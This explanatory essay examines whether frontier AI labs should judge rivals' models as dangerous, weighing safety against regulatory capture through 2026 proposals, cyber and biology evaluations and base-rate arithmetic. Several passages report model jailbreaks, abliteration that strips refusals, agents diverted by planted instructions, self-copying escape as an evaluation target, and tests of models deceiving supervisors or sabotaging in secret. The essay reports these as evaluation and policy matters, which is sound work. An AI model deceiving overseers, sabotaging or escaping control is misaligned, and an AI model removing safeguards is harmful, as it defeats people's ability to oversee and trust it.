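# Letting AI labs judge which outside models are dangerous: the safety case and the risk of protecting incumbents

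## Who would judge whose models

Several 2026 proposals would give the leading AI companies a part in deciding when other people's models are too dangerous to release or use. The proposals mainly concern models that could give real help with a cyberattack or with making a biological weapon. Some backers also worry about models that slip out of their makers' control. The leading companies know a great deal about testing for these dangers, but they also sell competing products.

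A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are frontier labs and also the incumbents, the companies that already lead the market. The assessor is whoever tests a model and reports whether it is dangerous, which may be a lab, an industry body, a government agency or a private auditor. An outside model is one that comes from someone other than the assessor or the companies that founded, fund or staff it. Whether a model is outside therefore depends on the assessor. Google's Gemini is an inside model for a testing body that Google funds, but an outside model for a government laboratory that takes no company's money. A start-up's first release is an outside model for both.

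Many outside models are open-weight, meaning that the maker publishes the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and anyone can download, run and modify them. Several Chinese companies release models this way. Releasing an open-weight model is a more consequential decision than offering a model through the maker's own servers, because nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded them. A company that hosts its model can later cut off a customer or withdraw the model.

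### Four decisions in any scheme

A scheme of this kind has to define which models it covers, what the test is, who judges the results, and what happens when a model fails. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, offered an early answer to all four questions in May 2023, when he asked a US Senate subcommittee to license the most powerful models. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), published on the website Tech Policy Press, records the hearing, and the senators' questions make it a good example.

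Altman wanted licences for models above a threshold of capability. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold would be, Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though the number would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he said would be harder to set but more accurate. He suggested two such abilities offhand, manipulating people's behaviour or beliefs and helping to create novel biological agents. The two kinds of threshold would affect small developers differently. A developer can work out before training whether its model will cross a computing threshold. A capability threshold can catch a small, cheap model that does something dangerous, but somebody has to test the model to find out whether the rule applies, and the developer may have to pay for the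 test even if it doesn't.

Altman proposed dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model can do, or give real help with, something seriously harmful. His example was whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. A model would have to pass before deployment, and independent experts would check it against stated "percentages of performance on question X or Y". Someone would have to choose the questions and the pass marks. The other two witnesses wanted different approaches. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, wanted the developer to make a safety case, an argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, for scientifically qualified outsiders to examine. That leaves more to the reviewers' judgement than a fixed pass mark does. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as in elections, rather than a licence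 for the technology itself, though under pressure from Senator Lindsey Graham she accepted that some tools might need one.

Altman proposed that a new agency judge the models, alongside independent auditors. Within about a minute, the discussion of who could do this competently had returned to the industry, when Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman himself would be qualified to administer the rules. The exchange was lighthearted. Altman replied that he loved his current job and offered to send the senator names.

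The agency could take away a licence, and Altman agreed with Graham that it should have the power to put a company out of business. In milder approaches, an assessor can publish a warning and leave buyers free to disagree with it, or a regulator can delay a release while the developer fixes the problem. A delay matters much more to a company with one product and enough money for a year than to a company with a dozen products, which may hardly notice.

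These decisions have to be considered together. Judging a competitor's model dangerous does the competitor little harm if the only consequence is a notice on a website. Rules that cover many models can seriously hurt a small developer even if all its models pass, because it may have to spend months on tests and paperwork.

### Three parts a lab can play

A frontier lab can take part in such a scheme by testing a rival's model itself, by funding a separate testing body or writing its tests, or by telling the government that a rival's model is dangerous and leaving the rest to officials. To see how these roles differ, suppose that Larch, an invented company of forty people, is about to publish the weights of a model that writes software. A report concludes that the model can guide a person with little training through breaking into a hospital's computer network, and that Larch should not release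 it.

Suppose a frontier lab with its own coding model wrote the report. The lab stands to win customers if Larch stays off the market. Its staff chose how hard to push the model, how many attempts to allow and which tools to supply, and an outsider will struggle to tell a thorough search from a hostile one. The lab also needed early access to test the model before release, so a competitor has now examined Larch's product closely.

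The work could instead go to a separate body with its own staff, funded by three frontier labs and using tests that the labs' engineers drafted. Nobody who signs the body's reports would gain a sale from them, so any bias would come from the drafting of the tests. For example, a test might give credit for monitoring customers' accounts and cutting off suspicious ones. The three labs can do this because they run their models on their own servers. Larch cannot, because it releases its model's weights, so it would lose marks for how it distributes its model. The criterion may be sound, since monitoring does stop some attackers, but it also suits the founding labs' business.

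In the last version, the lab sends its report to a government department, and officials decide to order Larch to wait. This removes the most obvious objection, that a competitor is the judge. But the officials may know little more than what the lab chose to tell them. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2023 hearing, warned the witnesses that without its own scientific expertise, a new agency would be no match for their companies: "you guys will run circles around 'em". Larch may never see the report or learn who wrote it.

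The finding about the hospital network could be correct every time. This makes these arrangements hard for outsiders to judge, because a true alarm from an interested party looks much like a false one, and Larch would protest in both cases.

### Leniency and severity

Frontier labs already test their own models, and people have long worried about that too. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months on evaluations, outside attempts to break the model and dangerous-capability tests before it released GPT-4. A lab earns revenue if its model passes and faces delay if it fails, so critics fear that it will be too lenient and let a dangerous model through.

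A lab assessing an outside model may instead be tempted to be too harsh, because failing the model does the lab no harm and may remove a competitor. Leniency is still a concern, because labs that expect to judge one another have a reason to go easy on one another. Some have also invested in one another. Senator Cory Booker pointed out at the hearing that Microsoft backed OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic. An industry body that applies the same test to its founders' models and everyone else's can be suspected of both leniency towards its founders and harshness towards outsiders, since the most convenient pass mark for the founders is one that their models meet and a newcomer's does not.

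Stricter tests and heavier penalties for failure are the usual remedies for leniency, and they would clearly improve a system in which labs assess their own models. They can be a poor choice when a lab assesses an outside model and has something to gain from failing it, because they make undue severity more likely and more harmful.

### From the 2023 hearing to July 2026

Altman's proposal drew accusations during the hearing that it would lead to regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the regulated industry, or its leading firms, at the public's expense. Marcus, who supported a licensing agency, described how this could happen. The rules would look like action but change little, except to create so much work that small companies drop out while large ones continue. Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to watch, and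 suggested letting injured people sue the companies instead. Blumenthal also wanted Congress to watch for rules that let big companies get bigger.

Altman had raised a version of the problem himself. He said regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that a rule a company like his could handle but a smaller one could not would be dangerous. Still, an essay on the economics site Econlib argued that a profit-seeking OpenAI has an incentive to limit the number of firms that enter its market "by government fiat", which is cheaper than staying ahead of them through relentless innovation. That argument would apply to any leading firm that asked for licensing, sincere or not. Hedger, a critic of licensing quoted in the DP Tribune, made the better point that even if Altman's motives were "purely noble", other large companies able to bear the cost of a licence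 would take advantage of the system. The same article quotes Altman's reply that "regulatory capture is bad" and that regulators should leave models below the threshold alone.

The exemption protects small models. It does less for a small company whose model crosses the threshold, which is the competitor an incumbent has most reason to fear. Altman also told the senators that a smaller model can still cause great harm. He said there are benefits to having fewer companies at the leading edge to monitor, but added that consumers need enough of them to have a choice.

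Congress did not create the agency. In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) described the hearing as very different from the one two years earlier.

Over five weeks in the summer of 2026, the heads of three frontier labs each published a plan for regulating the most capable models, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in July. During the same weeks, the US government twice intervened to restrict or delay new models because of what they might do in cyberattacks, first with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The labs were therefore choosing between kinds of intervention, some of which had already begun without a settled procedure.

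All three men wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and all three wanted the United States to set the terms. They agreed less on the four decisions, and each plan would give outside developers a different judge. Dario Amodei of Anthropic would cover models above a threshold of computing power and, according to Coin Insider, require third-party audits of them, with power to block a release or reverse it. He had in mind a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with authority from the first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, whose reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of entry to the US market. His paper, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, would let the body set the benchmarks that determine which models it covers. Altman now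 favoured a US-led international forum.

Hassabis's essay, published on 14 July, drew the warmest response. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* quoted Altman calling it "thoughtful", Jack Clark of Anthropic "excellent" and Elon Musk "a good starting point". The heads of Block, a payments company, and Box, which stores business documents, also endorsed the idea, though their companies have less to gain from a barrier around frontier models (Fortune, 2026). According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Bloomberg reported three days after the essay appeared that the White House was reviewing a proposal on the same template.

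The AI industry has never been unanimous about safety standards or outside testing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and held that each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral have signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, an international declaration that commits them to allow some independent testing of their models, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that Google and Meta had not. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that those three companies had begun to plan their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), without government oversight.

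The 2023 accusation of regulatory capture returned with the new plans. Axios observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a demanding certification process requires, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder to meet. We can't tell whether the accusation is fair from who supports the plans, because a company may back outside testing out of sincere fear of a catastrophe, fear of a cheaper competitor, or both. Each scheme has to be examined to establish when it protects the public and when it protects the companies that run it.

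## How a model made by someone else is tested

To judge whether Larch's model would help a person break into a hospital, an assessor first specifies the harm and chooses measurable tasks that stand for it. The assessor then gets the model to perform as well as possible on those tasks, checks whether the safeguards would stop a real attacker, and compares the model with the tools an attacker already has. Two honest assessors can make different choices at these steps and reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

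*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example to follow. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

### Choosing tasks that stand for the harm

Assessors can't test a model by having it attack a real hospital, so they break an attack into skills and test those. CAISI tested one of these skills with ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a copy of V8 that contains it and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The model earns credit at 16 stages, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the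 available credit, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57%.

ExploitBench gives the model the flaw at the start. An intruder in a hospital network would also have to move from machine to machine and carry out a long plan. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this on cyber ranges, simulated networks with built-in weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", featured in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. However, the range has no defenders, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. A model that completes the attack could probably attack a small, poorly protected organisation, but it might not succeed against a hospital with a competent security team.

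The choice of tasks can reverse the ranking of two models, so an assessor who reported only one set of results could put either model ahead. Mythos Preview beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, 57% to 41%, but GPT-5.5 led 71% to 66% on a set of 285 hacking puzzles. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi scored 50.5% on one set of cyber tasks, ahead of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss at 42.2%, but on another set it trailed gpt-oss, 40.0% to 49.5%.

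Developers choose tests too. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, published results suggesting that its V4 Pro model was about as good as US models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months, using a list of tests it had fixed before seeing the results. Some of those tests were private. Private tests matter because a model may have been trained on public questions, in which case a high score partly measures memorization. But a developer can't check a test it isn't allowed to see, so if Larch failed a private test that its rivals' engineers had drafted, it would have to take the result on trust.

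Help with biological weapons is harder to test than help with cyberattacks. Assessors can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they rely heavily on questions. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models exceed the institute's expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions by up to 60%. That is good evidence that the models have the knowledge, but a novice using one may still fail in the laboratory. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured whether the model answered sensitive questions and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A confident wrong answer would therefore have counted against the model as much as a correct one.

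### Getting the model's best performance

A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the tester asked badly. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, tools, more computing time or further training. It matters in a danger test because an attacker can keep trying for months after the assessor stops.

Small details in how a model is run affect its scores. Z.ai supplies a short prompt that tells GLM-5.2 how to lay out its answers to mathematics questions, and without it the model's scores fell by 5 to 10%. CAISI used the prompt and also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check its own installation. AISI set generous limits of five attempts at each short task and ten runs at the cyber range, but it made no special effort to adapt its methods to each open-weight model, and it warned that it had probably underestimated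 them slightly.

A model's score also depends on its harness, the program that passes information to the model, carries out its actions and manages what it remembers. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, CAISI tends to get lower scores than other evaluators. It thinks this is probably because of differences in the harness, the instructions and the amount of text a model may process. As a hypothetical example, a model might score 60% on a hacking test with a standard harness and 95% with one that its developer has tuned for it. If a regulator had set a threshold of 80%, the model would fall below it with the first harness and above it with the second.

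A common harness is fairer for ranking models, but an assessor who wants to know the worst that could happen should use the best harness available, because an attacker would. This creates a difficulty for outside developers, because the best harness takes skill and time to build and the assessor decides how much of each to devote to each developer's model.

Assessors also have to decide whether to count the average attempt or the best one. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers Moonshot's next major model, the subject of a policy fight that summer. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, but completed all the steps in one of its ten runs. If that one-in-ten rate were accurate and the runs were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of at least one complete attack. Ten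 runs are too few to estimate the rate with any confidence, but the average clearly understates what an attacker could achieve with repeated attempts.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on the same day in August. The tests mainly examined what the models were inclined to do in invented, difficult situations, such as whether they would help a user plan a crime or deceive a supervisor. The tests focused on bad behaviour more than on the ability to cause a catastrophe, but they are still a useful example of one lab examining another's product.

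Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, tested four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. A version of Claude, Anthropic's own model, made up the situations and played the users. Claude also scored about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. It was not given the models' names, though a model sometimes identified itself. The Anthropic team concluded that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Claude overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users who wanted drug recipes, bombs or advice on attacking a sports event.

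The Anthropic team had built its test software for Claude. OpenAI's models had to use tools through an unfamiliar text format, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of the transcripts, usually by writing that they would use a tool and then stopping. In a separate test of secret sabotage, Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of that difference to their own test software, which did not preserve a model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. They had to leave out OpenAI's o3-pro because it didn't work with their tools. This unfamiliarity made the rival's models look less capable, which in a test of dangerous capability would have made them look safer than they were. The usual worry is that a lab will make a rival's model look too dangerous.

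In one test of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI (2025) asked each model 60 forbidden questions in about 20 disguised forms and used an automatic grader to score the answers. Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read many of the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader's mistakes, which were more common for Claude. One question came from a landlord who wanted to keep out babies and disabled people while appearing to follow the law. Sonnet 4 refused, and the grader marked it correct. Opus 4 replied with a list of lawful criteria and a reminder to treat every applicant alike, and the grader marked it as a failure. The grader was suited to blunt refusals and was less accurate when a model declined more tactfully.

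OpenAI also ran 13 scenarios, 100 times each, to see whether models would break a promise or lie about their work. It had developed almost all of these scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models. That should have favored Claude, but OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

Both labs warned readers against exact comparisons, and they showed each other their results before publication. OpenAI also checked its grader by hand when the errors favoured OpenAI, which is encouraging. But neither lab could keep the other's model off the market, and each knew that its own products would be covered in the findings the other was about to publish. Larch has no team that could test a frontier lab's model in return, so its assessor would have less reason to be careful.

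### Safeguards, and how much access the assessor has

An assessor who uses a public interface has the same access as an ordinary customer, sending requests to the developer's servers and receiving the responses. If the model refuses a request, an outsider can't always tell whether the refusal came from the model's own training or from separate software that screens the conversation. The developer may also withhold the model's private reasoning. Anthropic's team had to drop the tests that relied on reading it.

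A developer can give the assessor more access than customers get. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some of the filters that run outside their models so that each could test the other's. CAISI, which has agreements with several labs, measured the abilities of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the screening software switched off. It then tested the safeguards of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the software on, as it is for the public. Testing both ways distinguishes what a model can do from what customers can get it to do, but it depends on the developer's cooperation. A developer that mistrusts the assessor, perhaps because a competitor funds the assessor, has good reason to refuse.

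Testers don't need the developer's permission to run a model whose weights they can download. CAISI copied GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran it on its own servers, where Z.ai could neither see the questions nor alter the answers. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model on examples of complying with harmful requests until it stops refusing. A quicker method, called abliteration, finds the pattern inside the model associated with refusing and suppresses it. Attackers can do the same, so it is most important to find out what an open-weight model can do with its refusals removed. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals in place and described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

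Even those results depended on how the tester worded the request. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests in which CAISI openly stated a criminal purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). It refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it without stating a purpose. A real attacker is unlikely to admit to a criminal purpose, so the second result is closer to what hospitals should expect.

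The best-known safeguard figures come from CAISI's September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the developer's service, so any filters on that service did not affect the results. The test set-up alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The gap matters most for casual misuse and for businesses that build on the model. A skilled attacker could remove the refusals from any open-weight model, including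 OpenAI's gpt-oss.

When the Commerce Department announced those results, it combined findings about dangers to different people. CAISI had found that DeepSeek's models were worse at hacking, easier to hijack and more inclined to repeat Chinese government narratives. A model that is bad at hacking is less of a threat to a hospital, while one that is easy to hijack is mainly a threat to whoever uses it. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the results proved that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI sells no competing model, but it belongs to a government that openly wanted American AI to win.

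### Dangerous compared with what?

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools, while absolute risk is the total. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit in London, explained in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) why assessors prefer to measure marginal risk. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their probability well, but assessors can often tell whether one model helps an attacker more than another. They still have to choose what to compare the model with, which could be a human expert, the tools of an earlier year, the developer's previous model or a competitor's current one.

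How dangerous Kimi K3 seems depends on what it is compared with. It would be a serious help to an attacker who otherwise had no AI, since UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had a way in. It is moderately more capable than GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench against GLM-5.2's 24%, and reached step 17 on the range against step 11. It is well behind the leading American models, which reached step 28.5 on average and gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while Kimi K3 never did.

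UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their screening software off, but the public can only use them with it on. Kimi K3 would look nearly harmless next to the unscreened models, but an attacker has to choose among the tools he can get. GLM-5.2 is therefore probably the better comparison for judging the added risk of misuse, while the American models are more useful for judging how far Moonshot has fallen behind. The agencies also called their assessment preliminary. They ran it before Moonshot published the weights, could use only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and based the model's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. TechInformed later reported that the weights had been published.

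The result of a strict marginal test also depends on the order in which models arrive. If two models are equally capable, the first adds all the risk and the second adds almost none, so the test would block the first and allow the second.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. In most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI used the cyber ranges and 70 short tasks, from problems for people with little security training to problems for experts with more than ten years' experience. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched a model that was nearly seven months older.

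V4 Pro fits the headline less well. It did worse on the range than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had not been a leader in hacking even when new, so V4 Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier on that test. It was two months behind on DeepSeek's chosen tests, five on AISI's short tasks and about eight on CAISI's broader set. Some of these tests cover more than hacking, so the numbers needn't agree. Still, a rule that held back any model within six months of the frontier would apply to V4 Pro if the gap were measured by DeepSeek's tests or AISI's short tasks, but not if it were measured by CAISI's set or the range.

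AISI presents the gap as time for network defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. On this view, even an open-weight model that trails the frontier by half a year can be dangerous. Cost also matters, because users can run a cheap, weaker model many more times for the same money. AISI estimated that, at the companies' own prices, a full run at the range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

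### How companies use the comparison for themselves

Frontier labs already judge one another's models when they decide how well to protect their own. Williams and colleagues read the safety policies that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025 and found that at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) took competitors' models into account, explicitly or by implication. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a highly capable model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI had to confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor and conclude that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. Anthropic's policy had a similar clause, and Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation if it used the clause.

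Meta instead treated a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this test would exempt two equally dangerous models, since an attacker who lost access to one could use the other.

To apply such a clause, a company has to establish that the other model is dangerous enough, that its safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards would add little risk. Williams and colleagues argue that companies usually lack the information to establish all three. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in 2025, it said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. What competitors publish about their models may be incomplete, flattering or based on different tests. Competitors keep some safeguards secret, and others can't be detected from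 the model's answers. The policies also don't explain how large an increase in risk would be meaningful.

Mistakes are also likely to favour the company that makes them. A company that overrates a rival's abilities, or underrates its safeguards, gets permission to spend less on its own safeguards. Under Anthropic's clause, the same judgement would also have led to a request for regulation. The company might sincerely believe its judgement, but the official receiving the request would be hearing from a company that had just saved money by reaching it.

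The argument that one more poorly protected model adds little risk has weaknesses. A terrorist may not know which model is the most helpful and may use the most famous one instead. He may find it hard to run a model on his own machines, or may get more from two models together than from either alone. Harms from ordinary use, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users regardless of what competitors do. Several small increases in risk, each reasonable by itself, can add up to a large one. Anyone assessing an outside model has to answer these objections before declaring that it adds no risk, and usually knows less about the model than its developer does.

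### How often a failed test would be wrong

CAISI's reports give scores, comparisons and judgements such as "mixed", and leave the reader to decide what to do. A licensing scheme needs a yes or a no, and needs it quickly if the model is open-weight. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but that the results stayed inside the government for months. By contrast, UK AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 findings a week after the model's release and before the weights were due.

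Suppose that developers submit 1,000 models to a test, that 5% of them are really dangerous, and that the test is right 90% of the time on dangerous and harmless models alike. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows the true ones. Of the 50 dangerous models, the test flags 45 and misses 5. Of the 950 harmless models, it correctly passes 855 and wrongly flags 95. It has flagged 140 models altogether, and only 45 of them are dangerous:

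(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.045 ÷ 0.140 ≈ 32%

More than two thirds of the models that failed would be harmless, even though the test is right nine times in ten. Harmless models are so much more common that the small share of them that fail by mistake outnumber the dangerous models that fail. A pass is much more reliable, since only 5 of the 860 models that passed, or about 0.6%, would be dangerous.

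The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on which models are tested. If one in five were dangerous, 69% of the flags would be correct, which is a reason to test only models that a cheaper check has already marked as powerful. The share also depends on how strict the test is. If an assessor with something to gain tightened the test until it caught 95% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 30% of harmless ones, it could truthfully advertise that it missed half as many dangerous models as before. But for every thousand models tested, it would catch only two or three more dangerous ones and block 190 more harmless ones, and only 14% of its flags would be correct.

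These numbers would make a permanent ban hard to defend. A short delay is easier to defend, especially for an open-weight model, because holding back 95 harmless models for a few weeks may be justified if it stops 45 dangerous ones that nobody could recall. The balance depends on how bad the harm would be and how much a delay would hurt a company like Larch. Mistaken bans would also be hard to discover, since a model that is never released has no record that could prove the assessor wrong.

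A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If the 140 flagged models took another test with the same accuracy, about 40 dangerous and 10 harmless ones would fail again, so about 81% of the models that failed twice would be dangerous. However, four or five dangerous models would pass the second test. If the second assessor used the same tasks, harness and automatic grader as the first, it would also tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. A grader that wrongly scored Opus 4's tactful answer as compliance would probably do so again.

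## The safety argument for assessing outside models

A test that holds back many harmless models needs a strong justification. The usual argument for giving frontier labs a part in judging other companies' models has five steps:

1. Some AI models can add to the risk of a catastrophe, and most of the victims would be people who never agreed to the risk.
2. One careless developer can undo the care of all the others, and competition punishes a company that tests while its rivals don't.
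3. Nobody can recall a model's weights after release, so somebody has to assess the model first.
4. The skill, computing power and knowledge of threats that testing requires are mostly inside the labs.
5. The labs should therefore take part in judging other companies' models.

A reader can accept the first four steps and still reject the last, because "taking part" can mean either helping the assessor or being the assessor.

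### Harm to people who never chose the risk

If Larch's model writes bad software, most of the harm falls on customers who chose to use it, and they can complain, sue or switch. If the model helps someone shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, and they may never have heard of Larch. Larch loses little from their injuries unless a court makes it pay, and a company of forty people couldn't pay for a catastrophe. The same applies to a large company, though it has more to lose in court.

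How much AI models add to the danger is disputed, especially in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little experience access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the staff who scored their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

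Only 4 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 in the internet group (6.6%), so the trial found no significant benefit from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

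The trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, but far fewer people finished. They calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect for beginners using the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, adds that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and check the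 answers.

AI helps novices much more with biology problems that they can solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that, across eight sets of such problems, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists human trials since 2023. Most of those that tested for a difference found no significant one. People who want strict rules can accurately cite Zhang, and people who don't can accurately cite Hong. The two sides disagree about whether a real attacker lacks knowledge or laboratory skill.

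The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger, partly because attacking a test network takes much the same skills as attacking a real one and no manual dexterity. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) measures the length of the tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time, in hours of work for a human expert. AISI had estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend. A later version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, finishing The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

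Only six of the tasks behind the trend would take an expert eight hours or more. The ranges still have no defenders, and AISI says the results don't show how well the models would do against defended systems.

The main objection to the first step is therefore that nobody has yet shown an AI model to be decisive in causing a catastrophe, and the best laboratory trial found no significant effect. The usual reply is that a duty to test needs less evidence than a ban, since testing is how we would get that evidence. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that much of the value of regulating frontier AI lies in gathering evidence before clearly dangerous properties appear. This is a good argument for testing, but a much weaker one for letting an assessor stop a release. The models in the biology trial and those with the best cyber results all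 came from leading labs, so the evidence gives no reason to test outside models more strictly than theirs.

### What one careless developer can undo

Attackers can choose which model to use. If nine developers block requests for help with an attack but a tenth, whose model is good enough, doesn't, the attacker will use that model, and the other nine developers' safeguards will protect very little.

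A developer that tests its models carefully may also lose business to one that doesn't. Suppose Larch and a competitor finish similar models in the same week, and proper testing takes two months. If only Larch tests, the competitor has two months to sign up Larch's customers. A rule requiring both to test would remove that advantage. A company could therefore sincerely want to test its models and want the law to make its rivals do the same.

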